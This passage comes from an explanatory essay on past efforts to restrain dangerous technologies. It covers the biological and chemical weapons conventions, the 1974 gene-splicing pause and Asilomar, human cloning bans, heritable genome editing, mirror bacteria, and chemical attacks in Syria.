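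Fluegel thinks that diplomats focused too much on these technical problems and should have used the speech to draw the United States into broader talks. By early December 2025 he thought the opportunity was being lost because nobody had followed up. The American objections to binding measures the following August suggest that the speech had not changed the government's position much.

### Current allegations

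In its annual reports on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) has said since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, but it has been more cautious about China and Iran. According to The Washington Times (2025), the latest report says that in 2024 China's military continued research with possible weapons uses and used AI in this work. All four governments deny having biological weapons. The department publishes little of its evidence, and outsiders have few ways to check. In 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite images of large new buildings at one of the three closed Russian military sites, but such images cannot show what scientists do inside.

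Russia also says that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine have worked on biological weapons, and in 2022 it became the first country to take a complaint under the convention to the Security Council. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

In 2026 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, published by Russian state media, reports that a Russian general, Alexei Rtishchev, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had violated the convention. The convention permits research for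 protection, so funding a laboratory that studies dangerous microbes is not a violation, but a government with a real weapons programme would offer the same defence.

### How much the norm mattered

Today no government says it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas nuclear powers mostly advertise their arsenals. CBW Events argues that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared and that the convention had "a major part to play" in this. Guterres also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe, though he was trying to persuade its members to strengthen it.

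The absence of admissions is weak evidence of what states do. The Soviet Union denied having biological weapons while it ran the largest programme in history, and South Africa had a small secret programme in the 1980s although it had joined the convention in 1975. Denial is also easy when nobody can inspect. Nixon's reasons may also explain why the weapons are rare: armies do not want something slow and unpredictable, particularly if they have nuclear weapons or powerful allies.

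The norm did make cheating more awkward. A state cannot threaten its enemies with a weapon it denies having, so a secret arsenal is of little use for deterrence, which is the main purpose of most nuclear arsenals. Secrecy also forced the Soviet Union to disguise its institutes, lie to its own doctors and give up outside help. These difficulties did not stop a superpower, but they would matter more to a smaller state that wanted a cheap deterrent.

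Attitudes have also changed since the 1940s. After the Second World War the United States protected Japanese scientists who had killed prisoners in biological experiments, in exchange for their data. Half a century later, a belief that the work was wrong helped to expose the Soviet programme. Pasechnik said he defected because he was horrified by his institute's work. Alibek had accepted assurances that the Americans also had a secret weapons programme. In December 1991 he toured American sites, saw no sign of one, and resigned soon afterwards. Both men had reason to present themselves well, and both had worked on the weapons for years before they objected. But Alibek's account suggests that Nixon's renunciation had some effect on the Soviet programme two decades later, by helping to persuade one of the people running it to resign.

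## From 1974: pauses on gene splicing, human cloning and heritable genome editing

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Scientists kept to the pause, which lasted seven months. People calling for restraint in biology have often taken it as a model since then, although the later cases are harder: cloned babies, genetic changes that children inherit, and a kind of bacterium that nobody yet knows how to make.

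### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that the hybrid could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in laboratories worldwide and in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

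The next year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Their method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that biologists who heard about the method at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its appeal in *Science* and *Nature*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the committee asked researchers to hold off on experiments with animal tumour viruses and on those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

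Berg's committee wanted time for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The 155 participants included 21 journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. In the final session they debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against the organisers' statement despite having signed the 1974 appeal. Cohen also voted against it.

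The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the recommendations in 1976. Each experiment needed two kinds of barrier:

- Physical containment had four levels. The lowest was ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.
- Biological containment had three levels and relied on weak bacteria. The lowest used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. The second used altered strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At the third, researchers also had to test this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

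A millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria, so even a small spill at the second level of biological containment could leave about ten survivors. The riskier experiments therefore needed both physical and biological barriers.

From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by 2015 they placed few limits on such work. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. It also reports that they had learned that genes move between species in nature, which made the hybrids seem less alien. In a passage collected in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), the historian Susan Wright argues that officials dismantled the controls "without anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards". The later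 safety record supports the decision to relax the guidelines but doesn't show that officials had good enough evidence when they made it.

### Why the pause held and what it left out

In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those in the United States had the same funder. Leaders of the field had signed the appeal, so a biologist who ignored it risked offending the reviewers of their next grant application. The pause was also short, and everyone knew that a conference would reconsider it within months. A biologist who waited did not fall behind rivals who were waiting too. Leo Szilard had asked more of physicists in 1939, when he wanted them to withhold finished work and give up the credit for it.

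The biologists also had reason to worry about doing nothing. At Asilomar the lawyer Roger Dworkin told them that courts tend to respect expert groups that regulate themselves, and that there was "precedent for ruining groups that don't". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign. It concludes that self-governance is more likely in a small field, when the risk is salient, when the government looks ready to step in, and when journals and respected scientists support it. The 1974 pause had all of these advantages, though six cases cannot establish much about causes.

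It did not keep politicians away for long. Congress debated several bills to control the research, but none became law, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Watson came to see the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. In 1977 Berg complained to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". But he later credited the scientists' openness with winning public trust and avoiding restrictive laws.

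Accounts of the pause say everyone observed it, which can only be true of open research, since nobody outside the Soviet Union could have known what its weapons scientists were doing. The Asilomar organisers left biological warfare and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. Berg defends the choice by arguing that these problems were far in the future and that a short meeting had to deal with the hazards of experiments people were already planning. His argument is reasonable for human engineering but less so for weapons, given the secret Soviet programme, though the participants could not have known about it.

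Other critics object to who made the decision. More than half of the participants came from American institutions, and most of the rest were scientists from other countries. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, rather than any particular rule. Shobita Parthasarathy suggests, in an editorial described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the wider public's concerns seriously.

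Berg doubted that the method would work again. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm before any organised opposition had formed, and they largely agreed that they wanted to resume their research safely. Later disputes over embryos and genes involved money and religious conviction, so better laboratories could not settle them. Scientists also soon acquired commercial interests. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first large genetic engineering company. Alexander Capron and Renie Schapiro, whom Peterson also quotes, warned in 2001 that if scientists with business ties called for restraint, people would suspect them of favouring a competing technology.

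The pause therefore shows that a small profession can stop briefly and design safety rules before anyone is hurt. It is weak evidence about long-term restraint, because nobody had to give up a valuable technology and the feared danger turned out to be small.

### Human cloning

To clone a mammal by nuclear transfer, a scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg and replaces them with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy. An electrical or chemical stimulus then makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. If it grows into an embryo, the scientist can transfer it to a surrogate mother's womb. The offspring is like a later-born identical twin of the copied animal, except for a small amount of DNA from the egg.

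In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep that Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had cloned from an adult ewe's udder cell. They had started with 277 reconstructed eggs, which produced 29 embryos and one lamb.

Governments reacted within days, although nobody had tried the method on people. President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to refrain from it. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature, and dozens of countries passed bans. Britain rushed through a law in 2001 after a court ruled that its embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. Some American states forbid human cloning, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that nobody may attempt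 it without the agency's permission.

The Senate could not agree on research cloning, in which scientists grow a cloned embryo for a few days and then destroy it to extract stem cells. These cells would match the patient who supplied the nucleus, so doctors hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but governments disagreed about research cloning because some regarded the embryo as a human life and others wanted the treatments.

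The same disagreement prevented a UN treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning alone, which nearly all members could have accepted. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning as well, and in 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, so supporters of the wider ban did not get a binding ban even on reproductive cloning. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government can read this as condemning all cloning, or only the cloning it considers incompatible with dignity. Britain and China voted against the declaration and continued to permit research cloning.

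Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Scientists have since overcome some of the technical obstacles. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and extracted stem cells from them, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned two macaque monkeys.

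Legal bans cannot fully explain why there are no cloned children. Many countries never passed one, and a determined doctor could have moved to one of them, as several said they would. But the bans did keep out reputable clinics and large companies, which had the skill to make the technique work.

Public opinion about a procedure that nobody has experienced may not last. Disgust at human cloning was widespread, and in a 2001 Gallup poll nearly nine in ten Americans called it morally wrong. But many people also found in vitro fertilisation (IVF) disturbing before the first birth in 1978, and they got used to it once healthy babies were born and infertile couples wanted the treatment.

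The danger to the child and the surrogate mother is a stronger explanation. In the monkey experiments, the team transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogates and got two healthy infants. It then transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells to 42 surrogates, and the only two infants born alive soon died. Copying an adult human would have required the second method. At similar rates, a human attempt would take dozens of women and probably produce miscarriages, stillbirths and dying babies. Few doctors would take part, even where it was legal.

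Demand also seems to have been weak. Most people who cannot conceive can use IVF, donated eggs or donated sperm, and a clone would be a new person, not a dead one brought back. By comparison, the public objects less to pet cloning, and few laws restrict it. Companies have cloned dogs for paying customers since the late 2000s, for as much as $100,000. Some demand was enough to create a business, even though the process wastes many embryos and surrogates.

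The danger of human cloning and weak demand for it probably did the most to prevent it. The law helped keep cloning dangerous by preventing the trials that would have made it safer. If nuclear transfer in primates became safe, preventing human cloning would depend much more on the bans and on people's disgust.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in the genome. The best-known tool, CRISPR, became widely available after 2012 and uses a short piece of genetic material to guide a cutting enzyme to its target. In one approved treatment for sickle cell disease, doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. The edit affects only the patient's blood, so the patient can still pass the disease to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

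Heritable editing instead changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo that will become a child. If it works, every cell in the child's body carries the change, including the cells that will later make eggs or sperm. Mistakes can therefore affect the child, who cannot consent to the edit, and pass to later generations.

In October 2015 the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, said that doctors should edit human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease and "without enacting modifications for descendants", according to UN News (2015). That December David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, chaired an international summit in Washington hosted by the American, British and Chinese academies of science. Its statement was slightly softer, calling heritable editing irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad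 social agreement on the proposed use. It allowed research on embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. As at Asilomar, the scientists set conditions for going ahead, but they named no one to decide when they had been met.

#### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui said he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. A third child was born later. He had used CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the father had HIV, to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Sperm washing could already prevent fathers from infecting their children, so the girls had little to gain from the edits. His own data suggested that the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people against HIV. The data also showed signs of mosaicism, meaning that some of a child's cells carry an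 edit and others do not.

Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade doctors to use edited embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious penalties. Investigators said He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2025 he was doing gene-editing research again, without support from the Chinese government, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

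Colleagues' disapproval did not expose the violation. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans and some advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. Disapproval worked better as a punishment. He Jiankui had expected fame but instead lost his university post and went to prison. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he also wanted to edit embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and no birth is known to have followed. One case of punishment and one apparent case of deterrence are weak evidence that disapproval works, although He Jiankui had found the technique easy enough that more attempts would not have been surprising.

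In March 2019, 45 years after his first appeal, Berg joined other scientists and ethicists in calling in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted all countries to forgo it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each could permit particular uses if it gave notice and consulted its public. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, strongly supported the proposal but other researchers were divided. Critics asked who would enforce a moratorium and who would lift it. A scientist willing to forge an ethics approval would presumably ignore a voluntary moratorium too, so it could only have worked through national laws.

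#### National law

China has had such a law since March 2021. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison, for up to seven years in the most serious cases. In the United States, Congress has since late 2015 forbidden the FDA to spend money on reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a trial cannot legally begin without that review. The restriction has lasted a decade, but Congress has to renew it every year, so opponents could end it by getting it left out of one spending bill. *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) describes heritable editing as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world.

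The rules can be less clear in other countries. In 2024 South Africa published research ethics guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing. Some ethicists read this as permission, but others pointed out that an existing health law appeared to forbid such editing. A company looking for a country that will let it proceed may accept this kind of uncertainty.

#### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

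On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two other organisations that represent scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of the other two, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, said it supported the moratorium because nobody has shown that the procedure is safe, few patients would need it, and there is no worldwide agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). The statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

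The argument about need is easy to check, because clinics can already test IVF embryos and transfer a healthy one. Suppose that each parent carries one copy of a recessive disease gene, so that an embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. If the clinic has five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is:

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1 per cent

If one parent carries a single copy of the gene variant for a dominant disease, each embryo has a one in two chance of inheriting it, and the chance that all five embryos do is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Couples often have fewer than five usable embryos, so screening fails more often in practice. But screening is useless in principle only in rare cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease. The calculation covers diseases caused by one gene. Editing many genes at once, to lower the risk of heart disease or to change height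 or intelligence, could attract far more customers, and that prospect worries critics most.

The three organisations had little to lose from the moratorium. Their members treat existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could turn the public against that work. Capron and Schapiro predicted that people would be suspicious of such motives, but the motives do not make the organisations' reasons wrong.

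Some companies want to go ahead. In late 2025 Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. In November the three organisations repeated their call, citing reports of "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing its editing technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Neither company can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, but both can do much of the preparatory work there. A finished method would make it easier to ask Congress to change the law or to open a clinic abroad.

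The technique is also improving. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing at that stage should reduce mosaicism, because every later cell descends from the edited one. Researchers are now using base editing, which converts one letter of DNA into another without cutting both strands. A news item listed by ISCT that month said that base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others", so the safety objection holds for now. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) again argued for waiting at least ten years, because of safety, the lack of medical need, and fears of eugenics and greater inequality.

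Heritable editing has been harder to restrain than cloning. It works well enough for one scientist with modest resources to have tried it, and investors now see a market. No further births have come to light in the eight years since He Jiankui's experiment, but that is a short time, and an edited child looks like any other. He Jiankui was caught because he wanted his work known, and a clinic that broke the rules quietly might escape notice.

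### Mirror bacteria

The call not to create mirror bacteria concerns an organism that does not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually assemble one in a laboratory.

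Some researchers had started trying to make mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The researchers were curious about how life works, and mirror cells might also have made useful drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly.

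In December 2024 two of the grant's recipients, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, joined 36 other scientists in warning against the idea. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the danger in steps:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and would probably respond poorly to reversed ones. Experiments have found that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies.
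2. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying, in people as well as in many animals and plants.
3. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work against them either.
4. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature. Engineers could also give them the ability to digest ordinary sugar.

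The result could be something like an invasive species that causes fatal infections in many kinds of host. The scientists admit that their analysis is uncertain, and most of them were sceptical at first. They doubt that containment would solve the problem. The biological containment of 1976 relied on weakened *E. coli*. A laboratory could similarly make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that nature does not supply, but someone else could later remove that safeguard with fairly ordinary skills. The scientists therefore go further than Asilomar did, recommending that nobody make mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work.

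The response was quick. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at another meeting in Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life without convincing evidence of safety. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also found no group known to be working on it in July 2026. This seems to be a real change in behaviour, rather than a promise by scientists who had never been interested, because people who had wanted to build mirror cells gave up the goal after studying the risks.

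But they gave it up early, when they had relatively little to lose. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists some features that have helped restraint in the past, including a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Mirror life has a long development path, but the mirror proteins and nucleic acids made along the way may be profitable as drugs.

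This makes it difficult to decide where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues want to leave work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells unrestricted, but prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins that a cell needs. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the components of mirror DNA, which would be a chokepoint if few companies sold them. The hardest case, which falls between what they would allow and what they would prevent, is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. It would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

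Existing treaties do not settle the matter either. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would not forbid a scientist from making a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. If governments wait, companies may already be selling drugs that depend on some of the steps governments would need to forbid.

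## From 1993: the destruction of chemical weapons and the attacks that followed

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to possess chemical weapons and gives inspectors the power to check. Until it took effect, governments relied on the Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of these weapons. That ban failed badly during the Iran-Iraq War, when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran.

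### Iraq's use of gas

Iraq began large-scale attacks on Iranian troops with mustard gas in 1983. In 1984 it became the first state known to use a nerve agent in battle. Nerve agents such as tabun and sarin block the enzyme that switches off nerve signals to the muscles, so victims can suffocate within minutes. Iraq later told UN inspectors that by the end of the war in 1988 it had used about 2,500 tonnes of chemical agents in some 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets.

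Iran and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol, so Iraq's chemical attacks violated it. Experts sent by the UN secretary-general confirmed in March 1984 that chemical weapons had been used. The Security Council condemned their use that month without saying who was responsible. It named Iraq two years later but never imposed sanctions for the attacks. Many governments feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of chemical weapons, and the United States gave Iraq military intelligence. Iran had no comparable chemical arsenal, so Iraq had little reason to fear retaliation in kind.

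In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people. Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken the town. Most of the victims were Iraqi citizens, and the Geneva Protocol arguably did not protect them because it was a promise between states.

Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from companies in West Germany and other Western countries, often by claiming it wanted to make pesticides. In 1985 Australia brought supplier governments together to coordinate their export controls. But the Protocol allowed Iraq to build its arsenal, and once Iraq used the weapons, other governments had political reasons to do little about it.

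### Why governments agreed to a ban on possession

Diplomats in Geneva had discussed a ban on possessing chemical weapons since the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections. In 1984 the American vice president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Some American officials supported the idea partly because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections that no government could refuse. American and British officials then worried about their own secret sites, and negotiators added protections for the countries being inspected.

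The end of the Cold War also made the weapons less useful. Both superpowers had built their stocks for a war in Europe that now seemed very unlikely. Old shells were leaking, and the US Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Bush at first wanted to keep a small reserve until every state with chemical weapons had joined the treaty. He dropped this condition in May 1991, after the United States defeated Iraq without using gas.

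The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. As when Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States was giving up weapons its armed forces could do without.

### How the convention works

Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare any they have, along with the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

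Under the convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, even if it is on none of the convention's lists, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student delegates. The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same general-purpose criterion. The lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and how closely inspectors watch them. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

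| Category | Examples | Peaceful uses | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Very few; a country may hold one tonne in total | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Limited, such as inks and dyes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Large-scale, such as plastics and pest control | 10 |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | Many | Almost everything else | 130 |

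Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The last group has roughly 4,000 plants worldwide, so at 130 visits a year, the average plant would wait about 30 years for an inspection. Some of these plants could switch to making weapons fairly easily, because their equipment can handle many chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned that rising costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing them.

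The convention also restricts trade with states that stay out. Members may not sell these states Schedule 1 chemicals or, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals, and may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a written assurance about how the buyer will use them. This commercial penalty for staying out differs from the NPT's incentive for joining, which is a promise of help with civilian technology.

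A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, as Wasil and colleagues explain. The host can delay the team for several days before letting it in, and may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

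No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. A government that asked for one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection may still discourage cheating, but less so if states expect that nobody will request one.

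### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The trade rules gave chemical companies a direct reason to support the convention. The main American industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. It lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

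The industry's reputation was another reason. Journalists had reported on the companies that supplied Iraq, and other firms wanted to distance themselves from that trade. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban. They also advised the negotiators on how to protect trade secrets. Several governments held trial inspections in working plants before the text was final.

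Inspections also threatened chemical firms less than biotechnology firms. Safety and environmental officials already visited chemical plants often, and an inspector could check for a nerve agent without learning the temperatures and catalysts that made a process profitable. A sample from a biotechnology firm could reveal much more. The draft biological protocol of 2001 had no comparable trade penalty, so biotechnology firms had little to lose by opposing it.

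### Destroying the declared stocks

Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria.

The convention required states to finish destroying their weapons by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the extended deadline. Russia lacked money in the 1990s, and the United States, Germany and other countries paid for some of its destruction plants. In the United States, people living near the storage sites objected to incinerators, so engineers developed other methods for the last two sites.

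The delays were clear breaches, but in 2011 the other members let the work continue under new target dates and stricter reporting, with only Iran voting against. Inspectors could see that both countries were destroying their weapons, so few governments suspected either of meaning to keep them. Anyone who judged the convention only by its deadlines would have thought it was failing in the years when its members were destroying most of the world's chemical weapons.

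Some older weapons remain. Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions in China in 1945, and the convention requires it to clear them up. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, or about 86 per cent. Inspectors still visit Belgium, France and Germany to check old munitions.

The convention has 193 members, covering 98 per cent of the world's population, according to InDepthNews. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. The claim that the world has destroyed its declared stocks does not cover North Korea, which outsiders believe has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

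### Syria joins and continues its attacks

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, an area outside Damascus held by opponents of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The United States threatened airstrikes, and Russia and the United States pressed Syria to join the convention instead (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). Syria joined within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships removed the chemicals in 2014, during Syria's civil war, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

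The declaration was false. OPCW staff identified 26 problems with it and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had listed 26 locations, but the organisation has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Incomplete declarations had also been a problem for nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991.

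Syrian forces also turned to chlorine, which helicopter crews dropped in pressurised cylinders and improvised bombs. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because cities need it to purify water. Using it as a weapon is still a violation, but removing a country's chlorine would be impractical.

Estimates of the number of attacks vary with the standard of evidence:

- The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 attacks in a 2019 study. It attributed about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to the jihadist group Islamic State.
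- The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 222, of which it attributes 217 to the government. It dates 184 of these to after the Security Council ordered Syria to disarm in September 2013.
- Human Rights Watch found 85 from August 2013 to February 2018 that met its stricter standard, and linked more than 50 to government forces.

All three counts show that attacks continued after Syria joined the convention, but the later ones were usually much smaller. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 deaths the Syrian Network recorded occurred at Ghouta.

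#### Finding out who was responsible

At first the OPCW's investigators could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who had done it. A joint team with the UN could name those responsible until Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, voted to create their own team to identify those responsible.

That team had reported on seven incidents by January 2026. It blamed the Syrian air force for using sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. It also blamed Islamic State for an attack in Marea in 2015 (OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)*, 2024). In its most recent report, on the town of Kafr Zeita, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one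 cylinder on a cave system on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people. The report appeared more than nine years after the attack, and the investigators had help from a new Syrian government that wanted the truth to come out.

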